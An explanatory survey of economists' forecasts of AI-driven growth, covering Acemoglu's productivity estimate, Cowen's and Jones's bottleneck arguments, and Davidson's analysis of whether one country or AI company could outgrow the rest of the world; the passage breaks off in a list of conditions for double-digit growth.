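# Economists skeptical of explosive AI growth, and what slower growth would mean for economic dominance

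## Explosive growth and how it could make one country or company dominant

Explosive growth means economic growth about ten times faster than the historical norm. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, set the threshold at 30 percent a year, compared with a world average of roughly 3 percent since 1900. Some people who build AI systems expect something like this in the 2030s. Many economists expect much slower growth, including Daron Acemoglu of MIT, Tyler Cowen of George Mason University and Charles Jones of Stanford, though their reasons differ considerably.

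The dispute over explosive growth matters for economic dominance as well as living standards. If growth keeps speeding up, a country or company that starts ahead might pull so far ahead that everyone else's output becomes negligible by comparison. Acemoglu and Cowen wrote mainly about growth, so any conclusions about dominance drawn from their work are inferences, and they depend on how much dominance requires fast growth.

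### Basic terms

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services an economy produces in a year. Its growth rate is the percentage by which it rises each year, after adjusting for inflation. Small differences in the growth rate compound into large differences in the size of the economy. An economy growing at 2 percent a year doubles in 35 years, at 5 percent in 14, at 15 percent in 5, and at 30 percent in a little over two and a half.

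Because people are bad at compounding in their heads, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, recommend first asking how much richer the country will be in 15 years, then working out the annual growth rate. Becoming twice as rich sounds like a lot but takes only 4.7 percent growth a year. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would make the country ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

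Output can rise because people work more or because firms install more machines. Any remaining growth is attributed to total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to the combined labor and capital used to produce it. Economists treat TFP as a rough measure of technology and organization.

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one task or input replaces another. Suppose one input becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to another. If σ is 0.5, firms use only about 5 percent more of it relative to the other, so its share of their spending falls. Inputs are called complements when σ is below one. For example, even if architectural drawings were free, building a house would still require builders. When σ is above one, firms shift so heavily to the cheaper input that its share of spending rises. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for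 Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI company Anthropic, use 0.5 for the tasks that make up an economy and note that other estimates fall both above and below one.

### How far apart the forecasts are

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over a decade range from 0.1 percent to 30 percent, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). The table gives the most relevant figures.

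| Who | When | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Daron Acemoglu | 2024 | About 0.1 point above the usual rate, over ten years |
| Tyler Cowen | August 2023 | A quarter to half a point above the usual rate |
| Tyler Cowen | June 2026 | A rise from about 2 percent to about 2.5 percent |
| Moll and Imas | September 2026 | 4 to 5 percent as a baseline for the next 10 to 15 years |
| Korinek and colleagues (Anthropic) | September 2026 | 2.4, 5.4 or 15.4 percent in 2030, depending on the scenario |
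| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | February 2026 | 10 to 15 percent |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI | June 2024 | 30 percent or more |

These figures are of different kinds. Acemoglu multiplied the share of tasks that AI can profitably take on by the savings on each. Cowen called his first figure a guess in Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI* (2023), and it has barely changed after three years of rapid progress in AI. In the keynote featured in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he says human bottlenecks will limit the rise in growth to half a point, the top of his original range. Moll and Imas expect the explosion in AI's capabilities to continue and say they are not making a forecast, but they have bet money that US growth per head will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033.

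Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their three scenarios. By 2030, AI affects 4 percent of the economy's tasks in the modest scenario and 30 percent in the extreme one. That 30 percent is roughly half of today's cognitive work, and AI more than doubles productivity on those tasks. Growth in the middle scenario, at 5.4 percent, would exceed the dot-com boom's best year, 4.7 percent in 1999. Even in the extreme scenario, growth reaches only half the threshold for explosive growth, but the model leaves out advanced robots and some of the feedback between research and automation, which are central to the case for explosive growth.

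Aschenbrenner's growth estimate includes feedback from robot factories building more robot factories. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he describes billions of AI researchers solving robotics, which leads to growth of 30 percent a year "and beyond" and quite possibly several doublings a year. He acknowledges that regulation and a preference for human nannies could hold down the overall GDP statistics.

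Survey respondents tend to agree with the low forecasts at the top of the table. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median forecast in every group was annual growth of 2.5 percent. But the economists also gave exceptionally rapid AI progress a 14 percent chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, and thought such progress could bring major increases in growth.

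### How one country could outgrow the rest

In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the now-standard name "decisive strategic advantage" to technological and other advantages great enough for an actor to achieve complete world domination. The obvious route is military, but Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by the research organization Forethought, describes an economic one. A country might outgrow all the others without attacking anyone or breaking an international norm. Davidson calls the essay speculative and treats its conclusions as tentative.

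The case for explosive growth starts from the claim that advanced AI would let an economy turn output into labor. Today an economy can reinvest its output in machines but cannot manufacture workers. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that labor, capital and technology all accumulated together over the last 10,000 years, because more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. World growth accelerated until richer families began having fewer children, which broke this feedback loop. AI and robots able to do all cognitive and physical work would restore it, since an economy could spend its output on new "workers" that produce more output.

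Reinvestment alone would make growth fast but steady. For growth to be superexponential, meaning that the percentage rate itself keeps rising, the new workers must also improve technology faster than further improvements get harder to find. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) formalize this as a requirement that the combined feedback from technology and reinvested output outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas. In their simulation, fully automating software research and only 5 percent of work elsewhere is enough to make growth go to infinity within six years. Economists take this premise more seriously than the table might suggest. Trammell and Korinek's literature review concludes that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate. Most skeptics instead doubt that anything like full automation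 will arrive soon.

The next step is that size begins to matter. Under ordinary exponential growth it does not. US output is about eight times Britain's, and if both grow at the same rate it will be eight times Britain's in a century. The Forethought essay instead puts each country on a hyperbolic path:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is starting output, t is time in years, and k sets the pace of growth. A country's growth rate at any moment equals k times its current output, so the larger economy also grows faster. If k = 0.01 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, they initially grow at 2 percent and 1 percent a year. At t = 40 the larger has reached 10 and the smaller about 1.67, a ratio of 6. At t = 49 they have reached 100 and about 1.96, a ratio of about 51. If both had grown exponentially at the same rate, the ratio would still be 2. The formula breaks down at t = 50, when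 the larger economy becomes infinite, so it can describe at most a period before physical limits take hold.

In a footnote to the Forethought essay, Davidson imagines a leader whose GDP is 50 percent bigger than a laggard's. At 3 percent annual growth, the leader is 14 years ahead. If both follow the same accelerating path, the gap stays at 14 years, but each year brings more growth. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, a factor of 128, and the leader produces more than 99 percent of the pair's combined output. The argument for dominance therefore depends on output doubling every couple of years. Davidson thinks it plausible that doublings could take weeks at the limits of technology.

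### Why half of world output matters

When two economies trade freely, their combined size drives their growth. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading, the countries producing the other three quarters could form a bloc, which would outgrow the United States on the same hyperbolic path. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country would therefore need to start with more than half of world output, either alone or as part of a bloc. This threshold assumes that all the other countries stick together, which is the hardest case for the leader. A leader with more than half could stop trading and still outgrow the rest, so it could also insist on terms of trade that keep it ahead.

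The Forethought essay cites the industrial revolution, when Britain's share of world output rose eightfold, as evidence that a country could get that far. A country that already produces a quarter of world output cannot multiply its share by eight, so Davidson instead multiplies the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's. The United States would go from 1:3 to 8:3, or about 72 percent of world output. China, starting at 1:4, would reach two thirds. But this is one historical case, and Britain must have started with less than an eighth of world output, where an eightfold gain is different from one that starts at a fifth or a quarter. The United States and its allies would not need such a gain as a bloc, because they already produce more than half of world output.

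Cutting off trade would hurt, since no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML, and an isolated United States would have to rediscover how to build them. In the Forethought essay's scenario, a sudden break might cut every country's output to a third, which would leave the leader's share unchanged. That result depends on every country losing the same fraction of its output. If a leader with 60 percent of world output lost two thirds of it while the others lost only half of theirs, the two sides would have equal output. Davidson thinks a gradual separation is more likely, and that a country expecting its economy to double every year might accept some slower months in exchange for dominance.

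A group that outgrows everyone else also sets a precedent that could be used against its own members. If 51 of 100 people with equal shares of the economy band together and outgrow the other 49, nothing obvious stops 26 of the 51 from then doing the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may refuse to join in the first place. Davidson finds the objection interesting but not fatal, because a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a single country has a government to stop part of it from splitting off.

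He worries much more about technological diffusion, the spread of the leader's technology to others through trade, copying, hiring or theft. He concludes that the leading AI country likely could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a well-coordinated effort to prevent that spread, and he does not know whether any country would make the effort. The lead also might not last. Once the leader reached the limits of technology, other countries would catch up, unless the leader had already claimed resources that nobody yet owns, above all the sun's energy in space.

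Even an overwhelming economic lead might fall short of Bostrom's definition. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace made this point in an exchange that Davidson posted beneath *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong. He noted that the US economy is 15 times Russia's and 1,000 times North Korea's, yet the United States can dominate neither because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this, but replied that an overwhelming economic lead would also bring a technological lead, which might eventually let the leader disable a rival's ability to strike back. That may be right, but the argument then depends on military power again.

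### Whether a single company could do it

In Davidson's scenario for a company, an AI firm first gains a monopoly on the most advanced AI, perhaps by automating its own research before anyone else and then buying up most of the world's computing power. This gives it nearly all of the world's cognitive labor, but output also needs factories, machines and robots. The Forethought essay puts the rest of the world's physical capital at about $400 trillion, four times annual world output of roughly $100 trillion. No company could buy that much, so the firm would have to start with some capital that builds more of itself, and overtake everyone else before a rival developed equally good AI.

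Suppose, generously, that a company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and then has nine months left. If the stock doubles every month, it reaches $512 trillion, enough to pass the rest of the world. But Davidson estimated that the doubling time just after human-level AI arrives would be about one year, and at that pace $1 trillion becomes less than $1.7 trillion in nine months. He judged the scenario plausible but unlikely, especially because governments would have strong security reasons to step in. But it is easier for a company than for a country to refuse deals that would hand its technology to others.

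Davidson later revised the calculation in the company's favor, after a reader asked why it started at human-level AI. In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, he explained that he had assumed firms learn to build better robots mainly by building a lot of them, so rivals with more factories would learn faster as soon as they had comparable AI. But much smarter AI might learn more from each robot. His calculation now starts when the "software intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software, has ended and rivals can begin to catch up. By then the company would have far stronger AI and would have had longer to experiment with robots.

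The most plausible case Davidson could construct has a six-month lead, about $250 billion of physical capital, and robots whose number doubles every month at first and then faster. The doubling has to speed up because six monthly doublings of $250 billion come to only $16 trillion. Davidson wrote that, on the economic fundamentals, he would "still bet against" the company.

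## Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on productivity

Every route to dominance described so far needs an economy that doubles within a few years at most. Daron Acemoglu's best-known estimate, from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), is that AI would raise total factor productivity in the United States by no more than 0.66 percent over an entire decade. At that pace, AI alone would take about a thousand years to double productivity.

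The paper appeared in print in the journal *Economic Policy* in 2025. Its method is simple enough to work through by hand, so it is easy to see why the estimate is small and what would have to change to make it larger.

### How the calculation works

Acemoglu uses a task-based model, in which output comes from many tasks and firms assign each one to people or to capital, including software. AI can make a task cheaper by taking it over or by helping the person who does it. To get from cheaper tasks to the whole economy, he relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten:

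Gain in TFP ≈ share of the economy affected × average cost saving

A family that spends 30 percent of its income on rent is about 3 percent better off if the rent falls by a tenth. Similarly, a large saving on a small part of the economy makes only a small difference overall.

Acemoglu combined two studies to estimate the share of US labor tasks that AI would affect. Eloundou and colleagues had used GPT-4 to help rate how much of the work in each occupation AI could do. After weighting occupations by their total wages, Acemoglu concluded that 20 percent of tasks were exposed to AI. But firms have no reason to use AI where it costs more than it saves. Svanberg and colleagues had found that computer vision, which is software that interprets images, would pay for itself in only 23 percent of exposed tasks. Acemoglu applied that figure to all kinds of AI and multiplied it by the 20 percent, which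 gave an estimate of 4.6 percent of tasks affected.

The cost saving comes from two experiments with AI assistants. Noy and Zhang found a gain of about 40 percent among professionals doing writing tasks, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found 14 percent among customer service agents. The average is 27 percent. Because that applies only to labor costs, which are a little over half of all costs in the affected industries, the overall saving is 14.4 percent. The full calculation is then:

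0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66 percent

GDP would rise somewhat more than TFP, because higher productivity encourages firms to invest. Acemoglu's main estimate is a GDP increase of 0.93 to 1.16 percent over the decade, or 1.4 to 1.56 percent if investment responds as it did to earlier automation. He doesn't count the extra investment as a further benefit to consumers, because people must consume less to pay for it.

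He then lowers the estimate, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. A customer's problem is either solved or not, so AI has a clear result to learn from, but a doctor treating someone with several illnesses may never find out whether another treatment would have worked better. Acemoglu estimates that at most 73 percent of exposed tasks are easy in this sense, and supposes that AI's gains on the hard ones are a quarter as large. This cuts the average gain by about a fifth and lowers the limit to 0.53 percent for TFP and 0.90 percent for GDP. He describes these assumptions as speculative.

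### What the estimate leaves out

Acemoglu's estimate excludes AI that transforms scientific research, because he thinks such large advances are unlikely within ten years. He also leaves out further improvements in tasks that machines already do, arguing that generative AI affects different tasks from those that robots and earlier software took over. This second omission matters more over longer periods, because an automated task can get cheaper every year as machines improve, but he counts only a single saving.

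The main estimate also excludes new tasks and products. Acemoglu accepts that these could raise productivity much more than making existing tasks cheaper would. But he thinks AI companies are mostly interested in automation and online advertising, and he worries that some new products, such as deepfakes and addictive social media, will be harmful. In a very speculative illustration, AI raises GDP by 2 percent while making people worse off by the equivalent of 0.72 percent of their consumption.

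Tyler Cowen thinks these omissions ruin Acemoglu's estimate. In an April 2024 Marginal Revolution post, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, he compares AI to international trade, where much of the benefit comes from new goods and from the least productive firms going out of business. Acemoglu's core model has only one good and no failing firms. Cowen also objects to the ten-year limit, because a forecast that stops just before the scientific gains arrive would be misleading even if correct.

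Cowen is right that the method can't show that the missing gains are small. He doesn't estimate them either, though he mentions in passing that a TFP gain of 0.71 percentage points a year would be plausible. That is about ten times Acemoglu's figure, but still far too little for explosive growth.

Acemoglu's most important omission, for the question of explosive growth, is full automation. He mentions forecasts of AI that can do essentially all human tasks, and cites Davidson's work on explosive growth in a footnote, but he doesn't model either. His estimate is for an economy in which AI affects 4.6 percent of tasks, so we can't use it to predict what would happen if AI could do nearly all of them.

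### How much the inputs matter

The 23 percent figure is the easiest to challenge, because it reflects what AI cost when Svanberg and colleagues did their study. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, point out that keeping it constant for a decade assumes that AI will not get cheaper. Using projections from the same computer vision study, they estimate that the profitable share would reach about 50 percent within ten years if costs fell by 22 percent a year, and about 80 percent if costs halved each year. When Acemoglu assumed cheaper computer chips, his estimate rose only to around 0.9 percent.

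Costs have since fallen faster than in any of these projections. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance had dropped by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or about 92 percent (13-fold) a year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) compare this to the price of a new car falling from $50,000 to $296 in two years.

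However, these are the costs of getting a certain score on tests of mathematics, science and games, and a firm that adopts AI has other expenses. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post comparing productivity estimates, gives the example of a paralegal who earns $40 an hour and uses AI to save five minutes on a 20-minute drafting task. The firm gains a little over $3 of the paralegal's time. Setting up the tool and checking for errors could easily cost that much, even if the AI were free.

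Acemoglu didn't publish an estimate for the case where AI becomes worth using for every exposed task, but replacing 23 percent with 100 percent in his formula gives 0.20 × 14.4 percent, or about 2.9 percent over ten years. That is more than four times his estimate but still less than 0.3 percentage points a year. In this model, cheaper AI produces rapid growth only if AI can also do more kinds of work or save more on each task.

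Aghion and Bunel put higher values into the same formula:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% |
| Exposed tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% |
| Saving on labor costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labor's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Aghion and Bunel's estimate is about 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times Acemoglu's, within a range of 0.07 to 1.24. The largest difference is in the first row. Their 60 percent comes from a study of the abilities jobs require, whereas Eloundou and colleagues looked at individual tasks. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that the 60 percent isn't strictly a share of GDP, so part of the gap comes from measuring different things. Their higher cost saving draws partly on an experiment by Peng and colleagues in which programmers became 56 percent more productive. Acemoglu left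 that experiment out of his main estimate because he doubted that such a large gain would apply widely.

As a check, Aghion and Bunel also compare AI with earlier technologies. AI would add 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth if it matched the effect of electricity in Europe in the 1920s, and 0.8 if it matched that of the American digital boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s. They expect the boost to end once the whole economy has adopted AI. Their figures exclude AI's ability to produce new ideas, which they think could raise growth permanently by an amount that is hard to estimate.

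Other economists' estimates fall in between. *Miracle or Myth?*, an OECD paper by Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), estimates that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth, based on a model of many industries that buy from one another.

The MIT Stone Center's online calculator, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, presents scenarios from Korinek and colleagues alongside the two earlier papers. The modest scenario has inputs close to Acemoglu's and raises TFP by 0.7 percent over six years, while the extreme scenario raises it by 13.4 percent. Both scenarios use the same model, so the almost twentyfold difference comes from the inputs. The disagreement is therefore about how much work AI will do by 2030 and how well it will do it.

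### Why the formula fails for very large changes

Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes, so putting 100 percent into every row would not reliably estimate the effect of full automation. The theorem uses each task's current share of spending, which changes when the task becomes much cheaper. The economists David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi showed in 2019 that the error can be large, and that its direction depends on how easily firms can substitute one input for another.

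If a task accounts for 10 percent of spending and its cost falls by 10 percent, productivity rises by 1.0 to 1.1 percent whether the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, 1 or 2, so the theorem works well. If the task's cost falls by 99 percent, the gain depends much more on the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.5, productivity rises by 21 percent, because the task soon makes up a tiny part of spending and further savings have little effect. With an elasticity of 1, it rises by 58 percent. With an elasticity of 2, firms reorganize production around the cheap task and become nearly eleven times as productive.

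This hardly affects Acemoglu's own figure, since a 14.4 percent saving on 4.6 percent of tasks is a small change. But it means that nobody can estimate the effect of full automation by scaling up his figure. The result could be too high or too low, depending mostly on bottlenecks, which Acemoglu doesn't try to measure.

### What the data show so far

If the gains arrive evenly, Acemoglu's forecast implies that AI should have raised productivity by less than 0.2 percent in total by late 2026. That is too small to detect in national statistics, so a lack of visible gains would fit his forecast, but it would also fit a forecast of much larger gains that arrive late. Aghion and Bunel note that electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity, because factories first had to be rebuilt around electric motors.

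AI has already raised US GDP by increasing spending, apart from any effect on productivity. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what would have happened without the boom in data centers. Companies are spending about $840 billion a year on data centers and their equipment, but this has raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because most of the equipment is imported. The effect is about 0.6 percent when the estimate includes the rise in the stock market, which encourages people to spend more.

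That figure is close to Acemoglu's 0.66 percent, but the two are unrelated because Furman measured extra demand. Building the same data centers would have raised GDP in much the same way even if they had never been switched on. He left AI's direct effect on productivity out of the calculation, and describes the signs of it so far as "debatable and not large".

Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026). They found that US productivity growth had picked up in recent years, but that the improvement mostly began before generative AI. When they did their analysis, largely in June 2026, most firms still used AI lightly or not at all. The economists nevertheless expect large and lasting effects, partly because AI is already speeding up research. One of their examples is the resolution of the Navier–Stokes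 problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Acemoglu's assumption that AI won't transform science within the decade looks much less safe than it did in 2024, although a mathematical result doesn't raise output until somebody finds a use for it.

Studies of individual tasks continue to suggest larger gains than the national figures do. One reason, Alex Imas writes in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, is that people in experiments are often told to use the AI tool and taught how, while ordinary workers may get neither. Records of real use avoid this problem. According to *AI Economics*, Anthropic estimated from its usage data in January 2026 that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth, or 0.7 to 1.2 after allowing for failed tasks and new bottlenecks. But the company assumed that anyone already using its AI for a task must find it worthwhile,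 which is reasonable for people who pay for the tool themselves but less so for employees whose managers have told them to use it.

### Whether Acemoglu has changed his mind

Acemoglu has not raised his estimate. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026), an interview published by Fortune in June, gives his forecast for the next decade as a TFP gain of roughly 0.55 percent, a GDP gain of 1 to 1.5 percent, and about 5 percent of tasks profitably automated. The TFP figure matches the lower of the two limits in the paper's first draft, from spring 2024. In November 2026 the MIT Stone Center still listed the published figure of 0.66 percent.

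Acemoglu accepts that AI has improved. In October 2026 he wrote that current models have "impressive capabilities", in posts collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026). But he doubts whether these capabilities will raise productivity. He told Fortune that automation brings large gains only where machines are much cheaper or better than people, and that he would expect more from AI that lets workers do things they couldn't do before.

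This is a fair reason to expect less than the benchmarks suggest, but a weaker defense of the 5 percent figure, which has barely moved while the cost of AI has fallen 13-fold a year. In The Irish Times' *Doubts creep in that generative AI can reverse stagnation of western productivity* (2024), Acemoglu was asked about AI's potential to make ageing economies more efficient, and said he would count it as a major change if AI automated about 40 percent of a typical worker's tasks. Putting 40 percent into his formula, with the same saving per task, gives a TFP gain of about 5.8 percent over ten years. That is close to Aghion and Bunel's estimate and far below explosive growth.

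Acemoglu expects little growth from AI but is still concerned about economic power. He told Fortune that people should be talking about the "enormous increase" in corporate power and monopoly, and he considers today's largest AI companies a clear case of it. Aghion and Bunel also worry about concentration, because a few large firms already control much of the data and computing power that AI needs and could slow growth by keeping new competitors out.

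## Why bottlenecks could keep growth slow even if AI is very capable

Acemoglu's estimate is low because he expects AI to take on only a few tasks profitably within ten years. Tyler Cowen and Charles Jones expect growth to rise slowly even if AI becomes extremely capable, because output also depends on things that AI doesn't speed up. Most of the disagreement among experts seems to be about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* broke down the differences between experts' forecasts and found that beliefs about this mattered more than beliefs about how quickly AI would progress.

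### Cowen's reasons for expecting a slow takeoff

In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) says he is as optimistic about AI technology as the average of the views he hears, often from people who work on it. His reasons for expecting a relatively slow take-off therefore don't depend on AI running into a technical limit.

He begins with cost disease, an idea from the economists William Baumol and William Bowen. When some industries become more productive and others don't, the stagnant ones take up a growing share of spending and slow overall growth more. Suppose people at first spend half their income on goods and half on personal care, and always consume the two in the same proportions. If AI raises productivity in goods by 30 percent a year while care never improves, the economy grows by 13 percent in the first year. By the eleventh year, goods are so cheap that they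 account for only about 7 percent of spending, and growth has fallen to 1.6 percent, even though productivity in goods is still rising by 30 percent a year.

Cowen thinks a big part of the US economy already resembles care in this example, especially government and the industries it subsidizes. He expects them to adopt AI slowly and use it badly. But cost disease only holds back growth where AI can't do the job, where the law forbids it, or where customers insist on a person. A robot that could look after people well would end the stagnation in the example.

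He also argues that human bottlenecks matter more as AI gets better. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, patients would still have to wait for the Food and Drug Administration to approve the drugs. Energy shortages and employees who hate AI are also bottlenecks. Governments can remove some bottlenecks when enough is at stake. American regulators authorized the first Covid vaccine within a year after scientists sequenced the virus. But testing a drug for a disease that progresses slowly takes years, even if the regulator is in a hurry.

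The O-ring argument is a more extreme version of the bottleneck argument. In Michael Kremer's 1993 model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, the worst component determines how well the whole product works. Cowen expects people to soon be the worst component wherever AI is strong. Someone who can't tell how much better the newest model is will waste most of the improvement. He adds that people with higher IQs earn only modestly more, which suggests to him that extra intelligence doesn't raise productivity dramatically.

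This argument is convincing for teams of people and machines, but it also gives firms a reason to remove the people. Cowen makes an exception for specialized calculations that need no human collaborator, and people who expect explosive growth are in effect predicting that this exception will become most of the economy. The evidence on IQ is even weaker, because it compares individual workers and we can infer little from that about the effect of adding millions of cheap ones.

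Cowen also argues from history that new technologies usually take longer than even well-informed observers predict, though he expects AI to spread faster than electricity did. He adds that American growth has stayed close to 2 percent a year. Jones (2026) makes the same observation in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* about the last 150 years, which included electrification, antibiotics and computers. Cowen admits that he can't explain why growth has been so steady, and he warns others who can't explain it not to confidently predict something very different.

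Jones suggests that ideas get harder to find, so the great inventions may have kept growth from slowing. AI might be just the latest invention to keep it at 2 percent. However, the pattern of 2 percent growth comes from an economy in which people did most of the thinking, and it doesn't hold for every country. China grew at nearly 10 percent a year for three decades, largely by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere.

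Finally, Cowen argued in February 2025 that market prices gave no sign that investors expected a rapid transformation. If investors expected to be several times richer within a decade, they would have less reason to save, and long-term interest rates should rise. Share prices have risen a lot since then, but investors can expect large profits at a few companies without expecting explosive growth across the whole economy. Investors can also be wrong about something that has never happened.

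Cowen's arguments support expecting less growth than AI's abilities would suggest, but they don't show why AI would add half a percentage point to annual growth, as he guessed, rather than three. He doubts that standard growth models can settle the number, because he sees AI as more like *Star Trek* technology landing in the backyard than an increase in labor or capital.

### The weak-link formula

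Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, nevertheless build such a model. In their task-based model every task is essential, and they call the ones that hold back the rest weak links. Because σ is below one, unlimited output of some tasks still leaves total output finite. If AI makes unlimited amounts of the tasks that account for a share s of today's costs, and nothing else changes, then:

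New GDP ÷ old GDP = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

When σ is 0.5, this works like a journey with several legs. If one leg takes up 2 percent of the travel time and becomes instantaneous, the journey takes 98 percent as long, so a traveler can make about 2 percent more journeys in a year. Software is about 2 percent of GDP, so unlimited free software would make the economy only about 2 percent larger. The formula gives these multiples of today's GDP for larger shares and other elasticities:

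| Share of costs that AI makes free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

This table is needed to interpret a figure in Jones's essay in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* (summer 2026). According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary by the journal's managing editor, Jones calculates that GDP would rise by 19 percent if AI replaced all cognitive labor, which the summary puts at half of the economy's inputs. With that share, the gain would be 100 percent if σ were 0.5 and 19 percent if it were 0.2. Jones probably used 0.2, since Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that value from the Jones and Tonetti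 paper. In the March 2026 version of that paper, Jones and Tonetti get almost the same result with cognitive labor at a third of GDP and σ at 0.3.

These are one-time gains, so their effect on growth depends on how long they take. Over ten years, a 19 percent gain adds about 1.8 percentage points a year and a 100 percent gain adds about 7.2. The first is several times Cowen's guess, and neither is close to explosive growth. But as the bottom row of the table shows, once AI does most of the work, a small change in σ changes the size of the gain enormously.

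Jones and Tonetti have two reasons for choosing a low σ. First, studies of how easily capital replaces labor mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. Those studies also capture firms' switching tasks from people to machines, so σ in Jones and Tonetti's model must be lower. Second, the share of the private business sector's income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the dot-com years and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, although a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing power could easily replace other inputs, the share should have kept rising.

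### Simulating the next fifty years

The formula takes the set of automated tasks as given. To estimate how quickly firms automate new ones, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list essential tasks in several industries and judge what fraction machines were doing in each decade. In American private business, the fraction rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. Machines also improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If firms had kept improving their machines after 1950 but given them no new tasks, at least 87 percent of TFP growth would have disappeared.

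The measurement is shaky because it relies on ChatGPT's estimate of how fast firms automated tasks. If the true rate was half that estimate, the 3.6-point gap shrinks to 0.1 points. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti described the use of ChatGPT as the weak link in their results.

They then add a feedback loop in which automation raises output, higher output funds more research, and research improves the machines until they can take over more tasks. In the first simulation, AI continues the historical pattern. Growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be with constant growth. The results look the same for the next 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or people keep 3 percent of them forever.

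In the second simulation, the whole economy automates as the computer industry did. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. But this simulation starts with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual rate. If the economy first had to speed up to that pace, the explosion would come later.

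In slides for a May 2026 talk, Jones put growth in the fast simulation at 13.0 percent in 2040, up from 9.6 percent in the March version. The slow simulation hardly changed.

Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback with a number, Φ. Growth eventually explodes if Φ is above one. Φ is 2.06 in their fast simulation and 0.95 in their slow one. A slightly different measurement could push the second figure above one, where it was in the January draft. Even at 0.95, growth eventually climbs toward 19 percent a year, but this takes so long that nobody alive today would see it. The model is therefore much better evidence for a delay than for a permanent limit.

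Jones himself expects the future to fall somewhere between his fast and slow scenarios, and thinks growth could exceed 5 percent a year once machines have taken over nearly all the weak links. His example of a delay is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than 20 years after the Pentagon's research agency held a desert race for driverless vehicles in 2005. He also writes that his perspective "will likely prove to be incorrect on many dimensions", which Kling (2026) quotes as a hedge in *AI links, 8/21/2026*.

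According to the author note in a Chinese translation of Jones's essay, *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), the AI company Anthropic approached him after the essay had reached the proof stage, and he became a paid employee on June 30, 2026, while on leave from Stanford. The timing makes it unlikely that the job influenced the essay, but the job is relevant to his later work.

### What double-digit growth would require

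Moll and Imas share much of this reasoning but state it differently. They readily accept that explosive growth is possible in theory, and say that a slightly extended version of a model they teach to undergraduates can produce it with innocent-looking numbers. Moll and Imas then list the conditions that they think would all have to hold for growth to reach double digits:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
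2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
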